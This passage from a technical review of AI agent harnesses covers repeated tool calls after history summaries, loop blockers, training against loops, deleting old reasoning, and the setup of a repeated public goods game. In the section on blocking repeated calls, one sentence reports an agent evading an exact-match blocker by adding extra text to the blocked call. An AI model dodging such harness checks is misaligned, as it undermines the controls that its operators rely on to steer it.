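After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the harness made it answer right after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right, because it could often work out the answer from memory.

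This explanation could also apply to IBIS, which records only the model's next action. A model might recognise that the results are irrelevant and open one anyway. But in IBIS, searching again is the correct response to irrelevant results, whereas the agents in the other study searched again too many times.

Giving the agents more information had limited success, and so did switching on thinking:

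- Stating the number of actions made the smaller models answer at the deadline, and doubling the limit simply moved their answers later.
- Showing a running count of useless results didn't make the smaller models stop in response to it.
- A written rule to answer after five useless results had at most a partial effect.
- Thinking made Qwen3-32B stop early whether or not the search tool was about to recover.

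The most reliable remedy was to have the harness enforce the rule by allowing only a final answer after the agent judged five consecutive results useless. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 across six conditions, including one in which the tool never failed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, partly based its decision to stop on the evidence. Its success rate rose from 40% to 51% when the tool failed throughout, but its gain across all six conditions was not statistically significant.

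The harness may not need the agent to judge whether a result is useful. In these tests, a simple program that marked a result as useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well. The limit of five would need adjusting elsewhere, because the tools in the main experiment recovered after at most three failures. If a tool takes longer to recover, the rule can make the agent give up when the next search would have worked.

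## Agents repeat tool calls when their history is summarised

Some agents send exactly the same tool call again and get the same answer. In *DeLoop*, researchers at Google and three universities measured this behaviour and found that most models repeated calls more often after the harness had replaced older history with a summary. They then used the repeated calls to train the models to make fewer of them.

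### Detecting a loop

The detector compares every step of a run with all the steps before it. It rewrites each tool call in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments don't matter, and pairs the call with the observation it returned:

xₜ = (aₜ in standard form, oₜ)

A step is a looping action if an identical pair occurred earlier in the run. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

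In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent called `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)`, received position 3,0 and went on with other work. Later it made the same call twice more and received 3,0 both times, because it had never marked the server there. The detector flags the second and third calls. If the agent had marked the server first, the search would have returned something new and would not have counted as a loop.

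This rule doesn't require judging whether a step was useful, but it misses a search repeated in new wording. It also flags a sensible retry if a temporary fault produces the same error message twice.

### Loop rates with and without summaries

The main tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B had up to 30 turns on each of 300 tasks, with greedy decoding. When the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages. It prompted the model to summarise everything in between and to include exact values, results and the actions already taken.

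Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% with summaries at 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% with summaries at 2,048 tokens. Summaries at 4,096 tokens also lowered its task success from 31.7% to 25.1%. Looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. This increase was limited to exact repeats, as near-duplicates, such as the same call with slightly different arguments, became less common.

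Loop rates also rose in larger Qwen3 models, from 33.3% to 42.9% at 14 billion parameters and from 26.0% to 38.5% at 32 billion, but Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way.

Google's Gemini models finished CodeGym tasks in fewer steps, so for them the harness wrote summaries at 1,400 tokens. Many runs still ended before that point. The table gives loop rates for all 300 tasks and for only those tasks on which the harness wrote a summary:

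| Model | All tasks, full history | All tasks, summaries on | Summarised tasks, full history | Summarised tasks, summaries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares 61.9% with 21.3%. This comparison mixes the effect of summaries with the effect of longer tasks, which produce more loops anyway. When the same tasks are compared, the increase is 1.9-fold. Even this figure may be too high, because a loop can make a run long enough to need a summary. The comparison over all 300 tasks avoids this problem and gives a 1.6-fold increase, though it includes many runs that never had a summary.

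These rates may not carry over to newer models. In *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 134 ALFWorld games within the 100-step limit. It took an average of 9.5 steps, which leaves little room for loops. But games this short hardly need a summary, so they don't show what the model would do after its history is summarised.

### Continuing from the same state

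In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single summary, which comparing whole runs can't do. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code. At 590 points where the harness had summarised MiniMax-M3's history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions. The agent had the summary in some continuations and the history from just before the summary in others.

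With the summary, agents took about 11 more failed actions per 100 continuations at the first step. Repeated calls rose by only 3 per 100 at that step and by more at the second. This order makes sense if the agent first tries to use something that is no longer in its context and then has to look it up again.

Summaries also made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished. At the last decision of a run, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it ended the task in 45% of samples with the summary, 67% with the full history, and 77% when the harness had cut off the older turns instead. Deletion may have worked better than summarising because it leaves the most recent steps word for word.

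Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the continuations to the end of the task in a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, reported in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. Of 197 summaries, 151 made the rest of the run longer on average, whereas chance would produce about half. The increase was usually small, with only 12 summaries adding more than five steps. Only 11 cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

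### Removing the record of one call

*DeLoop* also tests how removing the latest tool call and its observation from an agent's history affects its next action. The researchers reconstructed 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and its observation and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its observation, and in 48.8% when they were removed.

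Removing the record of a call made a repeat more likely, as deleting failed calls did for Gumaan's running agent. An agent that loops after a summary is therefore repeating the call because it is missing from its history, not because of repetition bias.

A second test kept the length of the history constant. It used 150 points at which the model had looped:

| What the history contained | Samples that repeated the call |
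|---|---|
| The original call and observation | 15.3% |
| A one-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

Length can't explain these differences. Rewording the record or crediting the agent with the call had little effect, so the call's result seems to account for most of the differences.

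In a third test, having actually run the call had a larger effect. Just before the model first made a call, it chose that call in 74% of samples. Adding a note that it had proposed the call but not run it left this rate unchanged. A note that also gave the expected result lowered the rate to 29%, and the real call with its result lowered it to 5%. At the later point where the model repeated the call, the rate had risen to 16.5% with the record of the call still present. The record may have less effect as more steps follow it, but part of the rise comes from selecting points where the model had repeated itself.

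### Why a record is not enough

Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs with every earlier call in its context. A small chance of looping at each step adds up over a run. An agent with a 3.3% chance of looping at each of 12 steps, about the length of these runs, would loop in roughly a third of runs (1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 0.33).

With summaries on, 25.2% of runs repeated a tool call whose full text was still in the context, close to the 29.0% for runs with full history. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the summary had replaced, so the extra repeats come from the summarised calls.

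Summaries that included a ledger of the actions the agent had tried did not reduce looping. The loop rate was 62.7% with the ledger and 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, compared with 57.3% for ordinary summaries. Each alternative had a single run over the 300 tasks, so differences of about five points could be chance. Retrieval memory, which stores old steps outside the context and fetches relevant ones, had a lower loop rate of 42.7%, but that is still well above the rate with full history.

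The researchers conclude that the agent often fails to use a record it has. The ledgers might also have been incomplete or wrong, since the one-line records in the edited-history test worked almost as well as the original. And better summaries can make a large difference elsewhere. Min and colleagues rewrote a summary prompt using examples of summaries that had caused more or fewer failed and repeated actions. These are the shares of AppWorld tasks solved:

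| Model | No summaries | Standard summary prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 84.5% |

They wrote the prompt with MiniMax-M3 and gave it to Kimi unchanged. However, the reported results are success rates, and an agent could solve more tasks while still repeating calls.

### Blocking the repeated call

A harness can also block repeated calls. The blocker in *DeLoop* returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. Only 5.7% of runs then executed a loop. (The paper's main table gives a loop rate of 46.7% because it also counts blocked calls.) But the agent still proposed calls it had already made, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. The number of steps hardly changed, and success was 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it. A blocker that checks only the call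 would also block useful repeats, such as the server search after the agent has marked the first server. An agent can also get around a blocker that looks for exact matches, as Gumaan's did by attaching extra text to the blocked call.

Yu and colleagues had more success blocking repeated actions in Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted actions. Jev is fast and cheap to run because it writes no reasoning. On its own, it solved 39 of 100 tasks in the navigation game MapReader, and 5,462 of its actions were ones it had already taken at least twice in the same state. Blocking those repeats cut them to about 40 and raised success to 62%. The harness could make Jev take its next-best option, whereas Qwen3-8B could propose the blocked call again.

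Handing control to a large language model for up to two actions whenever Jev began to loop worked much better. It raised success to an average of 99% across seven language models, although Jev with one of them still made 282 such repeats. Part of the reason is simply that these models are better players, as each could solve at least 98% of the tasks on its own. But timing seems to matter too. When GLM-5.3 took over at random moments for about the same number of actions, success was 74%, compared with 99% when it took over at loops. (The random takeovers also lasted one action instead of two.)

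Reminders, like blockers, can get an agent out of a loop without giving it a better idea of what to do next. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, added advice to the context when a coding agent kept repeating itself or ignored feedback. When the advice was warranted and came during a longer unproductive stretch, the agents substantially changed what they were doing in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. The share of bugs they fixed stayed close to the share without any advice.

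### How an escape becomes a training pair

*DeLoop* changes the model instead of the harness. It trains the model on pairs of actions from the agent's own runs. The rejected action is a looping action, and the chosen action is the first later step in the same run that is neither a looping action nor the same call. Given the history that preceded the looping action, *DeLoop* trains the model to prefer the chosen action, using the same preference loss that Wan and colleagues used against conversational inertia.

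In the server example, the repeated search is the rejected action and the agent's later `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)` is the chosen one. Making such a pair doesn't require knowing the right answer or whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

A weakness of this design is that the chosen action came later, when the agent may have known more. One pair rejects a repeated search and prefers `Done(answer=1)`, which ends the task. Moving that answer to an earlier point could teach the model to answer before it has the evidence. The researchers tested what Qwen3-8B had learned at 250 points where it used to loop:

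| Next action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| The recorded escape | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Ending the task | 3.6% | 24.0% |

The model repeated itself less but became no more likely to take the recorded escape. It mostly learned to stop.

The escapes still contributed to the training. The loop rate fell to 6.1% when the model was trained to choose the escapes and reject the loops, but only to 41.9% when random actions from the same history replaced the escapes. It fell to 37.7% when the model learned to imitate the escapes without rejecting the loops.

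### Fewer loops, with and without more success

These are the results with summaries at 4,096 tokens, where each model learned from its own runs:

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
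| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.5 | 5.7 |

Loops became much rarer in all four models, but only the two larger ones clearly solved more tasks. Qwen3-32B regained most of the nine points it had lost when its history was summarised.

Both models failed more often in runs with a loop. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs with a loop and 68% of those without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%, respectively. Loops may contribute to failure by wasting steps that the agent could have used, but a hard task can also cause both the loop and the failure, because the agent works on it for longer and has more opportunities to repeat itself.

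If loops fully explained Qwen3-8B's 17-point gap, lowering the loop rate by 51 points should have raised success by about 9 points (0.51 × 17), but success rose by less than one point. The same calculation for Qwen3-14B predicts a gain of 7 points, which matches the result. Loops may do harm mainly when the model would otherwise solve the task. The match for Qwen3-14B could also be a coincidence, since training changed more than the loops and the trained model had only one evaluation run.

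Some of the fall in the loop rate comes from shorter runs, which offer fewer chances to loop. An agent that can't tell a repeat from a new action can only loop less by doing less. If at least a share δ of its actions turn out to be loops, and it makes no more than ε looping actions per task on average, then its average number of actions can be at most

ε / δ

With δ = 10% and ε = 0.2, the agent can take only two actions per task after the first summary. Raising the learning rate cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the model took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

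In the standard version, shorter runs don't fully explain the drop in loop rate after training, because the rate also fell among runs of similar length. It fell from 33.2% to 13.1% in runs of 6 to 10 steps, and from 69.1% to 29.2% in runs of 11 to 20 steps. Stopping early also didn't reduce the number of successes overall. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both models solved 30.1% of runs, with the trained model averaging 2.7 steps and the untrained model 13.0.

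Qwen3-8B lost some useful behaviour after training. When it was reasonable to repeat an earlier call because that call had since returned something different, the model did so in 52% of samples before training and 36% after.

Adding pairs from household games and command-line tasks gave Qwen3-8B a loop rate of 10.1% and a success rate of 30.3% on CodeGym. This version also looped less in four other environments, but its success rate changed little. In AppWorld, for example, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9% and its success rate from 7.0% to 5.8%.

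### Reinforcement learning against repeats

*DeLoop* used reinforcement learning to penalise every looping action, which cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0%, with a success rate of 24.7%. A single reward per run for avoiding loops left the loop rate at 47.3%, probably because it doesn't identify the step at fault.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalised every step that returned an observation already seen in the run, whatever action produced it. The penalty for each step was one fortieth of the reward for success. A run with 20 observations, 14 of them distinct, has six repeats, so its total penalty would be 15% of that reward. If an environment returns the same message for every impossible action, the penalty applies to every such action after the first, even if the agent tries a different one each time.

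Two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, identical except for the penalty, were trained on ALFWorld. After 100 training steps, 37% of observations were repeats with the penalty and 59% without it. Failed actions after the first fell from 9.9 to 4.7 per run, and the success rate rose considerably.

After full training, Dupty and colleagues compared their model with one trained by GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method. On ALFWorld, 11.5% of their model's steps were repeats, compared with 45.3% for GiGPO. On WebShop the rates were much closer, at 40.8% and 43.3%, yet their model's success rate was 13 points higher than GiGPO's published result. Less repetition can't explain much of that gain, and the two models also differed in their underlying training algorithm. The researchers note that larger models may have fewer of these failures to correct.

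A broader approach charges the agent for every call and charges more for repeats. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, estimated in advance how many calls each training task needs and used the reward

reward = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))]

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − c)

V is 1 for a correct answer and at most a small fraction for a wrong one. The function tanh ranges between −1 and 1, γ sets how steeply the reward falls as u rises, and c is the share of the required evidence that the agent found. Suppose γ is 1, a task has a budget of five calls, and the agent answers correctly after six, having found all the required evidence. If none of the calls is a repeat, u is 1.2 and the reward is 0.90. If two are repeats, u is 1.6 and the reward is 0.73.

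Before training, 17.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs on the GAIA questions ended in a string of repeated calls. The trained model has a low-effort and a high-effort setting, which the user selects in the prompt. Low effort cut the average number of calls from 8.3 to 3.4 and left success almost unchanged, at 39.8% compared with 40.2% before training. High effort used 4.4 calls and raised success to 43.8%. Of the calls that low effort eliminated, a judge model classed 58% as repeats but 21% as necessary. The loss of necessary calls showed on four sets of questions that mostly needed only two facts, where Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer questions at both settings than before training. On one set, low effort reduced success from 75.8% to 63.2%.

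Rewarding an agent for making fewer calls during training can also lead it to almost stop using its tools. An earlier method, OTC-PO, measures each run against the shortest correct run in its group, so the target tightens as the model improves. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, it averaged only 0.01 calls per run after 300 steps. Their own reward fixes the call budget in advance and penalises missing evidence, and with it the same model kept making calls throughout training. On GAIA, its low-effort setting cut the number of calls from 10.7 to 5.2 and raised success from 51.3% to 57.4%.

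## When past reasoning should be kept or deleted

A summary replaces an agent's old reasoning, tool calls and results together. A harness can also treat them separately, for instance by deleting the reasoning behind each step and keeping the call and its result. The standard prompt format of the Qwen3 models drops each turn's thinking before the next turn, which may be part of the reason thinking protected these models from their earlier errors in the running sum. How much an agent loses when its old reasoning is deleted depends on whether it benefits from rereading that reasoning or only from writing new reasoning before it acts.

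### The lock task

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated these two benefits with a small simulated file system containing three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips one lock at random and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked.

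If `beta.log` starts unlocked and the job flips its lock twice, the file is unlocked again and the agent may move it. The agent can always work this out, because all commands and observations stay in the history. The versions of the test differ in whether the agent reasons before its current command, and in whether its earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. The violation rate V is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that target a locked one. Two differences then measure the two benefits:

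benefit of writing reasoning = V(no reasoning) − V(new reasoning, old reasoning deleted)

benefit of keeping reasoning = V(new reasoning, old reasoning deleted) − V(new reasoning, old reasoning kept)

For Qwen3-8B, the first was 20.9 percentage points and the second was 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model's violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much of the earlier replies the harness kept. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

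The extra tokens that reasoning gives the model to compute over don't explain its benefit. At 400 saved decision points, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about half of its attempts, whether it had no reasoning or a row of dots as long as its reasoning. With its own reasoning, it broke the rule in 6% of attempts. An accurate table of all the locks, placed right before the command, lowered the rate from about half to only 32%.

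The table's failure suggests that tracking the locks was not the main difficulty. In the ordinary runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that the record listed as locked and that no later event had changed. Fresh reasoning seems to help largely by letting the model connect what it can already read to the rule about what it may do.

### Old notes and new events

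Old reasoning did help when the model wrote no new reasoning. These are the violations per 100 decisions, from 400 saved decisions for each model:

| Model | Reasoning at the current step | Old reasoning deleted | Old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 9.75 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Part of the improvement came from Qwen3.5-9B taking fewer actions. It made 24 safe moves of log files when it had only its old reasoning, compared with 67 when it had only new reasoning.

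Most of these runs lasted eight turns or fewer. In 16-turn runs, keeping the old reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every step. Keeping reasoning may therefore help more in agents that work for hundreds of steps.

Old notes can also mislead a model. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and added an announcement that the file's lock had just flipped. Without new reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 10 cases when the prompt contained only its earlier commands, and in 31 when it also contained the notes. Outdated test reports similarly led models to break working programs.

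New reasoning reduced the 31 unsafe moves to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also flipped earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The model may have confused the new announcement with the older one, since unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun where the harness labelled each announcement with its position in the run.

A mistake in the current reasoning can override a correct history. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning a model had written for each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for that history, but it did in 43 of 114 cases when given the reasoning from the unlocked version.

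These results come from two fairly small models from one developer. The complete record of events also stayed in the prompt, so the model could always work out a deleted conclusion again. If a harness had deleted the announcements too, the old reasoning might have been the only remaining record of a lock's state.

### Deleting the most predictable reasoning

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested deletion on longer tasks using a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking switched on. The tasks came from WorkBuddyBench, which has 260 of them in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, the harness splits the agent's new reasoning into blocks at the blank lines. A second model, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, then scores how predictable each block is by averaging the entropy of its own predictions for the block's tokens. Entropy,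 which Schmied and colleagues measured for button choices, is low when one token has most of the probability. The harness replaces the lowest-scoring 80% of blocks with a placeholder and leaves every tool call and observation in place.

The harness deletes predictable blocks because they should add little to what the rest of the context already implies. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this, but their proof assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the blocks are chosen in advance. The harness has only another model's estimates of those probabilities, and it chooses the blocks after seeing their scores.

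The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718. The agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens and 14.4% fewer output tokens, and it read 33.3% fewer tokens from the cache of earlier computation. The four kinds of task differed widely:

| Tasks | Number | Reward, all reasoning kept | Reward, predictable reasoning deleted | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 | +6.4% |
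| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 | −2.5% |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 | −35.2% |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 | −37.2% |
| All | 260 | 0.699 | 0.718 | −25.5% |

The whole gain came from the security tasks. Across the other 200 tasks, the average reward fell from 0.765 to 0.721. The agent did better with deletion on 102 tasks and worse on 82, a difference that could well be due to chance.

The choice of blocks also probably didn't matter much. On a subset of 80 tasks, the reward was 0.627 with all the reasoning kept, 0.738 with the predictable blocks deleted, 0.718 with all old reasoning deleted, and about 0.68 with random tokens removed from the reasoning. Each of these deletions raised the reward on security tasks by at least 17 points out of 100. Either the full record made the agent perform worse on those tasks, or the run with the full record went unusually badly.

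Token savings depended little on how much text the harness deleted. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens cut total input by 54%, while deleting 20% cut it by 44%. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification, meaning that a small deletion can change the agent's next action and therefore the number of steps that follow. But the agent sampled at a temperature of 1, so two runs could differ considerably in length even without any deletion.

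Deleting only reasoning did less harm than a narrow sliding window, which also deletes actions and observations. On 40 tasks, the narrowest window lowered the score from 67.5 to 56.4 out of 100, while deleting predictable reasoning gave 70.3. However, the agent used 7% more tokens on these tasks when the reasoning was deleted.

### Conclusions that exist outside the reasoning

Wang and colleagues propose that reasoning becomes replaceable once its conclusions exist somewhere else the agent can read, such as code, a file or a tool result. Suppose the agent looking for the test server's port finds a base port of 8000 in one file and an offset of 80 in another. It reasons that the server must use port 8080, which appears in neither file. If the harness deletes the reasoning now, the agent has to work out the port again. Once the agent has written `port = 8080` into a test script, the script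 contains the conclusion, so the harness can delete the reasoning more safely.

The script may not record every conclusion the agent reached. If the agent had also found a third file with a different port and rejected it as outdated, that judgement would exist only in the reasoning. If the reasoning were deleted and the agent reopened the third file, it might change the script to use the outdated port.

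The evidence for the rule includes several controlled tests, in which Wang and colleagues fixed an agent's situation, changed what its history contained, and let it continue. In an office task, they varied which reasoning the agent could still see:

| Reasoning kept | Score for the finished task |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

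The latest reasoning evidently mattered more than all the earlier reasoning. This fits the rule, since the agent has had the least time to write its latest conclusions to a file or act on them. But the exact scores are uncertain. In a second test on an intermediate state of an office task, deleting all the reasoning only lowered the score from the same 0.872 to 0.815.

Another test began after the agent had saved the relevant code to disk. Clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, as the rule predicts. The agent could recover what it needed from the code, but it then wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning. This extra output must be included when calculating how many tokens deletion saves.

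The last test hid a tool result instead of reasoning. An agent had run a program and received an error message. When it could see the message, it edited the code next in all nine runs. When the harness hid the message, the agent ran a command in all nine runs and got the same error. This resembles how agents repeated tool calls after a summary had removed the earlier ones, and it explains why the rule protects observations.

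The lock task suggests that an external record can replace old reasoning only if the agent still reasons at the current step. Otherwise, the agent may act against correct facts it has on file. The Qwen models often ignored a correct table of the locks unless they also reasoned at the current step. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept reasoning at every step, regardless of what the harness had deleted.

Wang and colleagues also report risk figures, but these are weaker evidence because they come from comparing different moments in recorded runs. At 52 of 265 moments, the agent had reached a conclusion that existed only in its reasoning. In 67.3% of these cases, it later worked something out again, reasoned further or changed its plan, compared with 36.2% of the other cases. They call this extra work "risk", but it doesn't mean the agent failed. An agent halfway through a difficult plan is likely both to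 hold conclusions it hasn't written down and to have more thinking left to do, so the figures don't show that unwritten conclusions cause the extra work. The gap shrank to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 37) when they compared only moments from the same task.

### Replies to people

A chatbot's earlier replies differ from an agent's reasoning because they are finished answers that the user has read. Huang and colleagues found that models often answered better after the harness had shortened those replies. They also looked for answers that the old replies had made worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 729 answers by GPT-5.2 and found such "context pollution" in 14.3% of them. Most often, GPT-5.2 continued with its earlier approach although the user had asked for something else. In other cases, it carried over unsuitable code or an invented fact.

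To test whether length caused the pollution, Huang and colleagues took 96 of these answers, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. Length alone therefore doesn't cause the problem, but the result was partly inevitable, because a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. The researchers also chose only answers that the judge had already flagged, and some would probably have been free of pollution on a second try even with the original replies.

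In one new answer, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It had treated the unrelated text as its own, which is further evidence that a model infers authorship from where text appears in the conversation.

A harness can decide before each answer whether to include the model's old replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this decision for GPT-5.2. This preserved over 99% of the performance of always keeping the replies, while using 87% as many tokens.

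These findings may not carry over to agents, because an agent's old turns also record its actions. A chatbot that loses a program it wrote can write another from the user's request, but an agent that loses the record of a payment or file edit may repeat it, even though the first one already took effect. A chatbot's user can also notice a misunderstanding and restate the request, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work.

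### Developers' guidance and measurements

Similarly, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* told developers that they needn't send back old reasoning in an ordinary conversation, because OpenAI had trained its models to do without it. If the model calls a tool, however, developers have to return the reasoning along with the result, so that the model still has its reasons for making the call.

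Several developers have published scores with and without earlier reasoning. MiniMax (2025) reported these for its model M2:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

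The loss was smallest in coding, as the rule about external conclusions would predict. A coding agent puts much of its thinking into files, while a customer-service or research agent may hold its conclusions only in its reasoning. MiniMax didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost the most in coding (6.4 points out of 100) when its reasoning was deleted. MiniMax also built M2 to work with its reasoning preserved, so the model may do badly without it simply because the format is unfamiliar.

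OpenAI also reports higher scores when agents keep their earlier reasoning, though its comparisons include other changes. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends an interface that preserves reasoning between tool calls. According to The Decoder, the guide attributes a rise in GPT-5's score on a set of retail tasks, from 73.9% to 78.2%, to switching to that interface and passing on earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a much larger gain on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. The harness had started both preserving reasoning and compressing long histories, so the gain reflects the combined effect of both changes.

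Anthropic now keeps more of a model's past reasoning than it used to. An earlier version of *Context editing* describes a default that kept only the thinking from the model's last turn, where a turn includes every tool call up to the final reply. Under the current rules in *Thinking*, developers must return all thinking within a turn that uses tools, and most newer Claude models also keep the thinking from every earlier turn. Anthropic claims that this has no negative effect on performance but gives no measurements there.

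Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that deleted too much of the coding agent's past reasoning from March 26 to April 10, 2026. The agent was supposed to clear old thinking once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of thinking on every later turn. Users complained that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

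This was nearly the same condition as "only the latest" in the office task, where the score hadn't fallen. Session length may explain the different results, since a coding session that resumes after an hour can contain many decisions whose reasons the agent never wrote to a file. Complaints are a much rougher measure than a score, though, and for part of that time Anthropic had also lowered the agent's default reasoning effort.

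Developers who build harnesses for current Claude models can't use Wang and colleagues' method without changing it. Anthropic encrypts the full thinking and shows at most a summary, so a second model can't score the thinking block by block. Developers can still have Anthropic's servers clear whole blocks of thinking from earlier turns.

They can instead keep the reasoning and delete old tool results. In an internal test of search agents, Anthropic found that clearing old results improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when the agent could also save notes to a memory tool. Some of that gain probably came from keeping the context from filling up, which had ended some long runs early. A search agent's results are also unusually easy to replace. It can usually fetch a web page again, but its reason for dismissing the page may exist only in its reasoning.

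## Conduct in earlier rounds carries over to later ones

When an agent deals with the same partners many times, its history includes their conduct as well as its own. If a partner has stopped cooperating, the agent may have good reason to stop too, so a change in its behaviour isn't necessarily a bias. Researchers study this with repeated social dilemmas, games where each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do.

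### A repeated social dilemma

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play four such games against each other. In the public goods game, each of three players starts every round with one point and either contributes it or keeps it. The contributions grow by half, and all three players share the result equally, including anyone who kept their point. These are one player's points for a round:

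| The player's choice | Neither of the others contributes | One of them does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A player always earns half a point more in a round by keeping the point than by contributing it. But if all three players contribute, each gets 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 if they all keep their point.

Repeating the game changes the calculation because the other players can respond. The prompt gave each round a 99% chance of being followed by another, which means 99 further rounds on average. If keeping the point once makes the other two stop contributing for good, the player gains 0.5 points now but loses 0.5 in every later round, an average total loss of about 49.5.

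The threat of withdrawal therefore helps make cooperation worthwhile. This is the idea behind the folk theorem, the game theory result that self-interested players can sustain cooperation when they expect to keep meeting. Withdrawal also limits losses, since a player who contributes loses half a point per round if the others never do. An agent that stops cooperating with persistent defectors is using its history well.

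Never trying again is harder to justify. One more contribution loses 0.5 points if nobody responds and gains about 49.5 if it restores full cooperation for the rest of the game, so it is worth making if its chance of success is above roughly 1%. A long record of mutual defection is weak evidence about that chance, because it contains no recent offer that the others could have responded to.

### Cooperation with 2 and 80 visible rounds

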